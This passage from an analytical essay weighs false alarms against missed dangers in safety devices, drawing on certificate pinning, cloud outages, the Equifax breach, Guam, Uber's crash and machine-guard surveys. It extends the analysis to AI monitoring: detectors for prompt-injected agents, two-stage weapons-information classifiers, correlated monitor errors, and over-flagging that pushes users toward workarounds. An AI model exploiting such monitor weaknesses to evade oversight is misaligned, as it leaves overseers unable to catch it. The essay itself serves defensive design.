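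The browser would also refuse the genuine site if its owner lost the pinned keys or had listed the wrong ones. Suppose an owner sets a pin for 60 days and loses the keys the next day. Returning visitors can't connect for the remaining 59 days, and the owner can't send their browsers a correction, because it would have to travel over the connection the browsers are refusing. An expired certificate is much easier to fix, since a new one restores service at once.

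The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017) lists accidental lockout by administrators and abuse by hackers among the problems with key pinning. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* calls this abuse "hostile pinning", in which an attacker who briefly controls a site can set pins that keep visitors out even after the owner recovers it. The same page notes that very few sites had adopted pinning. Google announced in October 2017 that it would remove the feature, and Chrome dropped it in version 72.

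The prospect of false trips seems to have been enough to prompt this decision, without one famous outage. Google recommended Expect-CT as a replacement. It relies on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where anyone can look up the certificates that authorities have issued. A site owner who finds an unfamiliar certificate in the logs can have it revoked. Google considered this safer because owners could recover from their own mistakes.

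A correct pin stopped an impostor at the first attempt, at least for returning visitors. Certificate Transparency, which replaced pinning, only helps once somebody has read the log, and revoking the certificate after that is unreliable. The few sites that managed their pins well were therefore worse off. Nearly all other sites had no pins to lose, and they gained from the logs without having to configure anything. Google kept the pins built into Chrome itself for the time being. In *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, Palmer (2017) proposed removing those only once Chrome required Certificate Transparency for every publicly trusted certificate, so that the old protection would not end before the new one was complete.

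### Google Cloud and Cloudflare let traffic through

A system called Service Control checks that each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025 it crashed around the world. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), attributes the crash to new quota-checking code that Google had installed two weeks earlier. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

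Google had built in an off-switch for that part of the code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the switch within 40. In one large region, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, which includes Google's first notice, describes the repair as bypassing the quota check.

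Google promised to divide Service Control into separate modules and make it fail open, so that it could still serve requests when a check failed. This is reasonable for quotas, since the likely result is that some customers exceed their allowance for an hour. But Service Control also confirms that requests are authorised, and if that part failed open, strangers might be able to read customers' data. The incident report doesn't distinguish between the two, so whether the new design is an improvement depends largely on which checks Google meant.

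Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began in software that detects bots, automated visitors that many websites want to block. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database change filled a routine configuration file with duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits for a machine learning model to check, and the software could accept at most 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the program that relays visitors to websites crashed when trying to read it.

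Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites with rules against bots therefore turned away real people. A system that keeps running can still cause false trips if it falls back on the wrong value.

A month later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledged that a failure in the bot software should not have stopped traffic. The completion report, also called Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, appeared in May 2026. It says that a program that receives an unreadable configuration now keeps the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no good one, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers have chosen in advance for that product, and bot detection fails open.

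This is a better design for the bot software. With a slightly old file, the software still recognises most bots, and with no file it lets in some unwanted visitors but the website stays reachable. Langley's objection to soft-fail also has less force here, because Cloudflare generates the file itself and an outsider would find it hard to corrupt. The danger is that nobody notices the software is running on old data, as happened with Certainly's stored certificates. Cloudflare now also releases configuration changes gradually and monitors the effects, so it can detect a bad file while only a small share of traffic is affected.

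### At Equifax, an expired certificate let the thieves through

Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. The device needed a valid certificate to read encrypted traffic. When the certificate expired, the device failed open, meaning it let encrypted traffic through without inspecting it. This caused no outage and no customer complaints. In 2017 attackers broke into a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records, and the device missed the theft that followed.

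Tech Monitor's *Equifax security failures* relays a congressional report's findings. The attackers found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords, used them to reach 48 other databases, and sent about 9,000 queries, of which 265 returned personal data. The article adds that expired certificates also left another 67 of the company's web applications unable to raise intrusion alerts for almost two years.

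Official accounts differ on how long the device failed to inspect traffic. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the certificate's expiry about 10 months before the breach, according to a passage quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* gives 19 months. GAO's count ends when the breach began, while the committee's includes the theft itself. That explains only part of the difference, because the theft lasted less than three months, so the two must also disagree about when the certificate expired. GAO attributes its explanation to Equifax officials, who may not have had the right date. On either figure, Equifax had at least most of a year to renew the certificate before the attackers arrived.

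The certificate was one of more than 300 that the committee found Equifax had allowed to expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. If each expiry had cut off a website, staff would have heard about it within minutes, as MIT's did. But the device failed open without raising an alarm, so there was no outage to alert staff that the certificate needed renewing. Google and Cloudflare run the same risk wherever their redesigned checks fail open, unless somebody is watching for the failure.

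### The checks that nobody wrote about

These cases can't show how often an outage leads people to weaken a check. They are well known partly because the check was changed afterwards. When an operator renews a certificate and carries on as before, there is little to write about, so such cases rarely appear in a collection like this one. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because some people disable a check without telling anyone.

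Outages chosen without regard to what happened next would give a fairer picture, and the ones in the previous section come closer to this. Ericsson, MIT and Certainly each described a repair, and none reported removing the date check. The sample is small, and companies have reason to publish only the parts of a repair that reflect well on them, but these cases suggest that fixing the renewal process is a common response.

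Expiry checks on ordinary server certificates are the largest group to survive the outages they caused. They have caused outages for years, but browsers still enforce them, and they are becoming stricter. De Wet reports in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt was moving to 45-day certificates, a change affecting 700 million websites.

One likely reason is that website owners, who suffer most when a server certificate expires, can't switch the check off. It runs in their visitors' browsers, under rules set by companies that lose little when someone else's website goes down. Owners can usually get a new certificate within minutes, so renewing is also the easiest fix. In November 2020, by contrast, Mac users couldn't repair Apple's server but could block it with a one-line command.

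## Do false alarms lead people to disable protective devices?

Ye and OSHA warn that people bypass safeguards that keep interrupting them. Neither tested this, but there is evidence from outside computing. Households have taken down smoke alarms, nurses have silenced monitors, air traffic staff have switched off an altitude warning, engineers have delayed a car's braking, and machine operators have bypassed safety guards. False alarms clearly explain some of these acts. But when researchers asked people in detail why they bypassed guards on factory machines, most of the answers were about something other than false alarms.

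Smoke alarms and hospital monitors only give warnings, so people can ignore them and may lose the protection even though the device still works. An interlock stops the machine whether or not the operator believes there is a danger, so the operator must either accept the stop or bypass the interlock. Evidence about alarms is therefore a good guide to how people come to distrust a device, but a poorer guide to how often they would disable an interlock.

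### Smoke alarms and hospital monitors

*Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* describes a large programme that installed smoke alarms in homes in Cape Town, South Africa. Nuisance alarms became more frequent over time, people gradually stopped reacting to them, and many households removed the devices. Steam and smoke from cooking often set off the alarms, especially when the food was oily or burnt. Cigarettes, baths, burning herbs and wood-fired heaters also triggered them, and inspections suggested that dust and insects had got into some devices.

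Ye and OSHA would expect this pattern, but false alarms were not the only reason that homes lost their protection. Some alarms came down or fell off during building work, and nobody put them back. Disbelief is also hard to separate from annoyance. Someone whose alarm sounds at every meal may disable it because they have concluded that it never means fire, or because they want the noise to stop.

The alarm's location also mattered. Nuisance alarms were most frequent in small homes and in those with no partition between the cooking area and the bedroom, where installers usually put the device. Alarms near the top of a sloping roof, where smoke and steam collect, were also more prone to them. The researchers therefore proposed changing both the device and how it is installed.

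In hospitals, false alarms are one of several influences on whether staff disable alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compared how intensive-care nurses responded to alarms before and after the introduction of a manual on handling them. The researchers counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the patient's signs, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. They counted it as ineffective if the nurse responded late, or silenced, ignored or deactivated the alarm without investigating. Ineffective responses fell from 61.1 per cent before the manual to 53.06 per cent afterwards.

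These figures don't show how often people disabled alarms, because they count late responses together with deactivated alarms. The before-and-after comparison also can't rule out that other changes on the wards caused the improvement. If the manual did cause it, the result suggests that instruction can change how people respond to alarms. The improvement was modest, and more than half of the responses were still ineffective.

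### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam, a US island in the Pacific. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an accident summary by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control.

The radar computer at Guam had a function that alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low, so that they can warn its pilots. It gave no alert for this flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the FAA had deliberately restricted the function to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) explains that the function could respond only to aircraft in a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. That ring makes up less than 4 per cent of the area within 55 nautical miles, and aircraft about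 to land are far from it.

Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed on the restriction as a temporary measure until someone found a better solution. Investigators found no record of the agreement. The restriction took effect in February 1995. That July, evaluators of the facility noted that the warning was inhibited and said that a notice to pilots had gone out, but nobody could later find the notice. A new version of the software kept the setting in April 1996. By the time of the crash, the restriction had been in place for about 30 months.

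Guam is strong evidence that false alarms can lead an organisation to switch off a protective device, because the motive is unusually well documented, but it is weaker evidence that the decision caused the crash. The NTSB put the crew's failures first. The captain did not properly brief or fly the approach, and the other two crew members did not effectively monitor him. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The NTSB also listed the FAA's restriction of the warning and its poor management of the system as contributing to the accident.

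Switching off nearly all the coverage was probably more drastic than the problem required. The FAA adjusted the warning's settings to reduce excessive alarms and restored it 17 days after the crash. It still produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day, but the FAA left it on while staff worked to reduce them further. The chronology does not give the earlier number, so it is unclear how far the new settings made it possible to keep the warning on, and how far people were simply more willing to tolerate false alarms after so many deaths.

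The FAA then rechecked the warning at all 193 sites that had it. Aspen, Colorado, and Palm Springs, California, were producing many low-altitude alarms, so staff there had evidently not silenced the system as staff in Guam had, which shows that frequent alarms do not always lead to a bypass. However, test flights at 23 sites found an inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina, that the FAA had not known about. Before the crash, inspectors did not have to check the warning when they inspected a new radar, so a site could lose some of its coverage without anyone noticing.

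### The delayed brakes at Tempe

Designers trying to prevent false alarms can also weaken a safeguard before it has annoyed any user. In March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The NTSB found that Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

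At that point Uber's design prevented emergency braking for one second, while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this pause because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Nothing alerted the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

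The pause probably didn't make the crash unavoidable. When it began, avoiding her already required harder braking than Uber's limit allowed, although the car could brake about 30 per cent harder than that limit on that road. Braking at once might still have made the impact less severe. The NTSB found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risks of testing on public roads. Uber later changed the system so that it would also brake to make a crash less severe.

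Uber's concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Those figures don't show how many, if any, followed unnecessary braking.

Uber had delayed the brakes because it relied on the operator to compensate, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for removing the second operator from its cars and rarely checking what the remaining one was doing.

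The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The reason was conflicts between the two systems rather than false alarms. Volvo and Uber said that the systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, so the real figures might have been worse. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, which suggests that the conflict was solvable.

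### Machine guards and the reasons for defeating them

Evidence about guards on factory machines comes mainly from Germany, where researchers for the statutory accident insurers surveyed metalworking companies in 2004. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes the survey's two questionnaires. The short one collected the general views of 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety professionals. The longer one covered 202 machines on which inspectors had found a bypassed guard or learned of one from staff. IFA, the insurers' research institute, has since called the survey the only systematic investigation of the subject.

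The main result was that respondents believed, on average, that about 37 per cent of protective devices on machines were defeated. Tables published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, put the average estimates at 14.11 per cent permanently defeated and 22.72 per cent temporarily. Nobody counted the devices. Opinions varied widely, and the companies' own safety professionals gave lower estimates, totalling 32 per cent. DGUV later wrote that the study had revealed that over a third of safeguards were bypassed, but a survey of opinions cannot establish this.

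The short questionnaire also asked, without suggesting any answers, why people defeat protective devices. The researchers sorted the 1,605 reasons they received as follows.

| Reason | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time, working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or performance | 226 | 14% |
| Poor ergonomics of the machine or device | 177 | 11% |
| Making certain operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
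| Making the work simpler or easier | 122 | 8% |
| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Not knowing the danger, or not thinking about it | 99 | 6% |
| Ignoring or underestimating the risk | 80 | 5% |
| Organisational obstacles | 19 | 1% |
| Other | 20 | 1% |

The list doesn't include false trips. Someone who meant them might have written "poor ergonomics" or "saving time", so the true share is probably above zero. But if many people had named false trips, the researchers would presumably have given them a category.

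This weakens Ye's claim less than it seems to, because a guard switch has few ways to be wrong. It only needs to detect whether the guard is open, and when an operator opens the guard to reach a moving tool, the trip is correct. The survey therefore shows how people react to correct trips that get in their way, and provides little evidence about detectors that often misfire.

For the 202 machines, respondents scored ten ways a guard might hinder the work on a scale from 1 to 4. Blocking the view scored worst, at 2.6, ahead of restricting what the machine could do, slowing it down and interrupting the process. Among the machines whose guards people had defeated for automatic running or for setting up, about 30 to 40 per cent offered no safe way to do that work with the guard in use. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) likewise reports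 that operators of some machines couldn't use certain modes without a bypass.

In 69 per cent of cases, people who had defeated a guard for one task did not restore it for automatic running. According to the DGUV report, defeating a guard took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of the bypasses needed no specially made or purchased tool. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's technicians had shown staff how to do it.

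Respondents estimated that clearing a fault took 59 per cent longer with the guard in use, so a fault that takes 10 minutes to clear with a bypass would take about 16 without one. The operator would then recover those 12 minutes after roughly two faults. The estimate comes from only 68 answers, and a few very high ones raise the average, but even if the real delay were half as long, the operator would recover the time after about four faults.

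The study's longer questionnaire covered only machines with defeated guards, so it can't show whether those guards hindered work more than intact ones did. Respondents also filled in about 69 per cent of these questionnaires after the visit instead of at the machine, which gave them time to forget or revise the reasons for defeating the guards.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives some indirect evidence by comparing types of device. It reports a later survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. Some 45.4 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 14.9 per cent said so of a group that includes light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and two-hand controls. A light barrier stops the machine when a person or an object interrupts its beam, so if false trips were the main cause of bypasses,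 one might expect people to defeat light barriers more often than guards. DGUV explains the difference by saying that people find these devices less of a hindrance, but the devices may also be harder to defeat, and the figures don't separate light barriers from the rest of the group.

Respondents to the later survey estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines across all industries. The earlier figure of 37 per cent was for devices in metalworking, so the two figures don't show a fall. The closest match in the later survey is the estimate for wood and metal companies, which was 39.6 per cent.

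Managers may also influence how often safeguards are defeated. Where a superior had known about a defeated safeguard, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere. DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' enormous influence. But managers are also more likely to know about defeated safeguards in factories that have many of them, which may explain some of the difference.

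### Three routes to a bypass

The cases involve three reasons for a bypass. People may not believe the alarm, they may believe it but find stopping too disruptive, or the device may make the job impossible. If every false trip disappeared, people who had stopped believing the alarm would gradually have reason to trust it again. Those who found stopping too disruptive would have fewer stops to avoid, but the correct ones would be just as disruptive as before. Removing false trips would not help where the device made the job impossible.

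Disbelief is the route Ye describes, and the Cape Town alarms are the clearest example here. The remedy is to make the alarm right more often, by moving it away from the cooker, adjusting its settings or using a better sensor. In DGUV's later survey, 72.4 per cent of respondents chose intelligent safeguards as a way to stop people defeating protective devices, more than chose any other measure. Examples include cameras that can tell a person from a piece of machinery. It also helps if people can check an alarm for themselves. In Security Management's *7 Red Flags that Equipment Safety Is Compromised*, two engineers recommend showing operators how readings have changed over time, so that they can tell a real problem from a nuisance alarm.

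Some people trust the device but doubt the danger, and a better sensor won't persuade them. The German operators rated the danger from their defeated guards at 2.53 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety professionals rated it at 4.23. The DGUV report attributes the gap to the operators' experience of working at such a machine every day without an accident, which leads them to conclude that it is harmless. Training is the more suitable remedy for them. The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard, though, since they averaged 3.94 when company staff helped fill in the questionnaire and 4.5 when staff did not.

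Disruptive shutdowns can lead people to bypass a safety system even if every trip is correct. The engineers in Security Management describe a test facility where a safety system shut down the whole operation whenever someone loaded material. The temperature then drifted out of its permitted range, and staff had to wait for it to recover before they could resume testing. This put them under pressure to bypass the system altogether. A more accurate sensor would not have helped, because the system had correctly detected the loading. The remedy is a less disruptive stop, such as one that halts only the dangerous part of the machine or lets it restart quickly. The engineers also suggest responding in steps, with an alert first and a shutdown only if conditions get worse.

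The Mac users who blocked Apple's server probably did so because they wanted their applications to open. They could have believed that revocation checks catch malware and still blocked the server. Apple's remedy was to store the server's answers for longer, so that Macs needed to contact it less often.

The third route needs a different remedy. If a guard hides the cutting tool from a machinist who has to watch it while setting up the machine, making the switch harder to defeat would only stop the work or encourage a cruder bypass. According to DGUV's guidance, people often defeat safeguards because the machine lacks a suitable operating mode. A manufacturer can supply one, such as inching with the guard open. Similarly, Uber and Volvo needed a way for two braking systems to work in the same car.

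People may disable a protective device for more than one reason. At Guam, controllers may have stopped believing the altitude warning, found it too distracting, or both. The chronology records only that the FAA wanted fewer nuisance alerts. New settings were a suitable remedy in either case. On a factory machine, the right remedy depends more on the reason, because an expensive sensor won't help an operator who needs a better view. To identify the reason, the German researchers asked operators what they gained from the bypass and what change to the machine would make it unnecessary.

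## How should false trips be weighed against missed ones?

The right balance between false and missed trips depends on how rare the danger is, how much harm each kind of error does, and whether people will leave the device switched on.

### When danger is rare, most flags are false

Suppose an AI company runs a detector over 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. The detector flags 95 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it raises about 1,000 false flags and 9.5 true ones, so under 1 per cent of its flags are true.

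In general, let d be the share of sessions that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous sessions that the detector flags, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The share of flags that are true, called precision, is then

precision = dh / (dh + (1 − d)f).

When dangerous sessions are very rare, the false-flag rate affects precision far more than the share of dangerous sessions caught. If the detector caught all 10 dangerous sessions, precision would still be about 1 per cent. Cutting the false-flag rate to a tenth of its current level would raise precision to nearly 9 per cent.

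Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for software that detects break-ins on computer systems. He imagined a small site producing 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be true. Axelsson believed that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even if there were few enough to investigate all of them, but he didn't test this.

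Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested software that looks for agents that have obeyed an attacker's instructions, planted in something like an email or a web page. One of the detectors would score an attacked session higher than a harmless one about 88 per cent of the time. But if 2 per cent of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 1 in 100,000 were attacked, the rate used above, the same error rates would give about 25,000.

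Published test results tend to hide this. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. Precision also depends on the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks. With attacks still at 2 per cent, changing only that share moved the detector's precision between 3.9 and 11.7 per cent.

A second reviewer can remove most of the false flags. Suppose it looks only at flagged sessions, and confirms 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. About 8.6 true flags and 10 false ones remain, so roughly 46 per cent of the remaining flags are true. But total detection falls from 95 to 85.5 per cent, because both reviewers now have to catch a dangerous session.

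*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems, explains the gain in terms of odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a session is dangerous by its ratio of h to f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 100,000. The detector multiplies them by 950 and the reviewer by 90, which gives odds of 0.855 to 1, or a probability of 46 per cent.

This multiplication is valid only if the two stages make their mistakes independently. If the reviewer repeated the detector's verdict on one flag in ten, about 109 false flags would remain instead of 10, and precision would drop to about 7 per cent. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so they amount to "one detector with extra latency".

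Anthropic has built a two-stage system of this kind to stop people extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its models. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first stage in one version used little compute and sent about 10 per cent of traffic to a second stage that used more. A later version flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic in a trial, or 500 exchanges per million, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38 per cent for the company's earlier system. If only 10 exchanges in a million were dangerous, at least 98 per cent of those 500 flags would still be false.

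An average rate also doesn't show who gets the false flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in a general test but 26 per cent of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. Still, a working chemist might face many more false trips than the average user, and so have more reason to look for a way around the safeguard.

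### When a stop is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't prove that a detector is too sensitive, because a missed danger may do far more harm than an unnecessary stop. Suppose stopping does harm C whether or not there is a danger, and carrying on does harm L if there is one. The average harm from carrying on is then L multiplied by the probability of danger, so stopping is better when that probability is greater than C/L.

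Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable. Calling out six villagers for an hour costs about $60, and a wolf might eat three sheep worth $600 in total. So the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his alarms might then be false.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general rule, with a separate cost for each outcome. If a false trip costs F, a missed trip costs M and correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold is F/(F + M). The two rules agree when the costs are measured from the same baseline. A false trip costs C, while a missed trip loses L but avoids the stopping cost C, so F = C, M = L − C and the threshold is C/L. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

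Applied to the million sessions, the rule gives a different answer for each group.

| Sessions | Chance of danger | Worth stopping if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with no reviewer | 0.94% | 106 × C |
| Flagged, and the reviewer confirms | 46% | 2.2 × C |
| Flagged, but the reviewer clears | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 × C |
| Never flagged | about 1 in 2 million | about 2 million × C |

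The reviewer is therefore useful only if a missed danger is less than about 1,000 times as harmful as a stop. Above that ratio, the company would do better to stop every flagged session, including the ones the reviewer clears.

A less disruptive response lowers C, so it makes sense at a lower probability of danger. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against impersonation and fraud, gives the example of calling someone back before a large transfer. More false alarms may be acceptable if they lead to a callback than if they block routine calls. Similarly, sending a suspicious request to a less capable model might be worthwhile where refusing it would not be, provided the weaker model prevents the harm.

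The same work suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is an attack, a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interferes with 0.1 per cent of harmless cases has a precision of 47 per cent. That is about the same as the second reviewer's precision in the example above, but without the need for a second opinion. However, the defence doesn't protect against attacks on decisions it doesn't check.

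### A sensitive device that people switch off

The threshold rule assumes that the interlock is on. Let b be the fraction of the time that people bypass it, and p the probability that it misses a danger when it is on. Protection then fails with probability

b + (1 − b)p.

A device that misses more dangers can still protect people better if they bypass it less often. Suppose a sensitive device misses only 1 per cent of dangers, but its false trips annoy people so much that they bypass it 20 per cent of the time. Protection fails with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.208. If a less sensitive device misses 5 per cent of dangers but people bypass it only 1 per cent of the time, the probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.06.

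The advantage reverses if people bypass the sensitive device less than 5 per cent of the time, or if they bypass it for some other reason, such as a guard that blocks their view. In the second case, the designer has raised p to 0.05 and left b at 0.20, so protection fails with probability 0.24, which is worse than before.

The formula also assumes that bypasses are unrelated to danger, but people may bypass a guard precisely when they need to reach a moving tool. So b should be the chance that the interlock is off when the danger occurs, which could be much higher than its average over the year. Supervised bypasses while the machine is cold and empty would instead make b lower than that average.

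Process engineers already count time out of service in a similar way. The PDS method, which Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, adds the probability that a safety function has failed to the probability that it is down for testing or repair, plus a term for failures that don't depend on testing. Adding these probabilities is a good approximation when they are small. For the sensitive device above, it gives 0.21 instead of 0.208.

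Disconnecting safety devices for repair can leave a process unprotected for more of the time than hidden faults do. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, considers a pair of safety devices, either of which can stop the process. Each develops a hidden dangerous fault about once per million hours, staff test them once a year, and a repair takes a month. Hidden faults alone leave the process unprotected with probability 0.000026. Disconnecting both devices during every repair adds 0.00146, about 57 times as much. Disconnecting only the broken one adds about 0.000037.

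It is much harder to predict how far b will fall if a device trips less often. Roulston and Smith modelled this for weather warnings. In their simplest version, the share of people who act on a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it, so if forecasters warn whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 30 per cent, 30 per cent of people respond. Suppose also that acting costs almost nothing and that forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. With a threshold of w, the loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to w(1 − w²). The factor w is the response rate, and 1 − w² is the share of storms that get a warning. The product is greatest when w is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent.

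The ordinary rule would put the threshold close to zero, since C is so small. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for early warnings of severe weather, and that imperfect compliance might justify one that high.

Roulston and Smith found much less benefit for rare events. When confident forecasts were uncommon and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5 per cent. Most warnings were too uncertain for people to act on, and there were few certain ones to issue instead. An AI company looking for 10 dangerous sessions in a million may be closer to this position. But Roulston and Smith assumed their response curves rather than measuring them, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood. The smoke alarms in Cape Town and the altitude warning at Guam support the idea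 that false alarms raise b, but don't show by how much.

### Letting several devices vote

A designer can also install several devices, called channels, and have them vote. In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can trip the system. Two-of-two requires both channels to agree, and two-of-three requires any two. A detector whose flags need a reviewer's confirmation is a two-of-two arrangement, which is why it had fewer false trips and more missed ones.

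The standard approximations need four quantities:

- u is the average number of hidden faults per year that would stop a channel from tripping.
- T is the time in years between tests, which reveal those faults.
- s is the average number of false signals per year from one channel.
- r is the time in years that it takes to repair a channel after a false signal.

The formulas for missed trips come from the same slides as the repair example. Lundteigen and Rausand published formulas for false trips in 2008, and Ye derives the versions used here. The worked figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that each channel has a hidden fault once in 50 years and a false signal once in 10 years, that staff test it every year, and that a repair takes one day.

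| Arrangement | Probability of a missed trip | Worked figure | False trips per year | Worked figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | uT/2 | 0.01 | s | 0.1 |
| One of two | (uT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2s | 0.2 |
| Two of two | uT | 0.02 | 2s²r | 0.00005 |
| Two of three | (uT)² | 0.0004 | 6s²r | 0.00016 |

With one channel, a hidden fault begins at a random moment between tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. That gives uT/2. Two of two doubles this, because a fault in either channel blocks the trip. It has hardly any false trips, though, because the other channel would have to give a false signal during the day it takes to repair the first. One of two shows the tradeoff that Lundteigen and Rausand describe in their slides on spurious trips, "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". It misses a trip only if both channels have failed, but a false signal from either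 one stops the system.

In theory, requiring two of three channels to agree before a trip reduces both missed dangers and false trips. Compared with a single channel, this arrangement misses one twenty-fifth as many dangers and trips falsely about once in 6,000 years instead of once in 10. Real systems are unlikely to do so well, because the formulas assume that the channels fail independently.

### Faults that reach every channel

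Engineers usually allow for common-cause failures with a number called the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a channel's faults that affect all the channels at once. For two of three, the formulas become

missed trips: ((1 − β)uT)² + βuT/2

false trips per year: 6((1 − β)s)²r + βs.

If β is 10 per cent, the worked figure for missed trips rises from 0.0004 to 0.0013, and shared faults account for about three-quarters of the new figure. False trips increase much more, from about once in 6,000 years to once in 99, and almost all of them come from shared faults. So once a system needs at least two votes to trip, adding channels does little to prevent false trips unless it also reduces β.

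False trips and missed trips may need different values of β. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a sticking valve actuator, which can prevent the valve from closing in an emergency but won't make it close when it shouldn't. A checklist for estimating one β may therefore be unsuitable for the other.

Certificate expiry is an extreme common-cause failure. If three channels share one certificate and are designed to trip when it expires, all three trip on the same date and the vote is unanimous. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that nobody renews the certificate, expiry adds 0.01 false trips a year, about 60 times the 0.00016 from independent faults. Giving each channel its own certificate would help little if all three expired on the same day and depended on the same renewal program. Staggered dates help if staff replace each expired certificate before the next one expires. If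 the channels fail open instead of tripping, as the inspection device at Equifax did, a forgotten renewal removes all three protections at once.

AI classifiers also share mistakes, even when they have no component in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors. They calculate the effective size of a group of n judges as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

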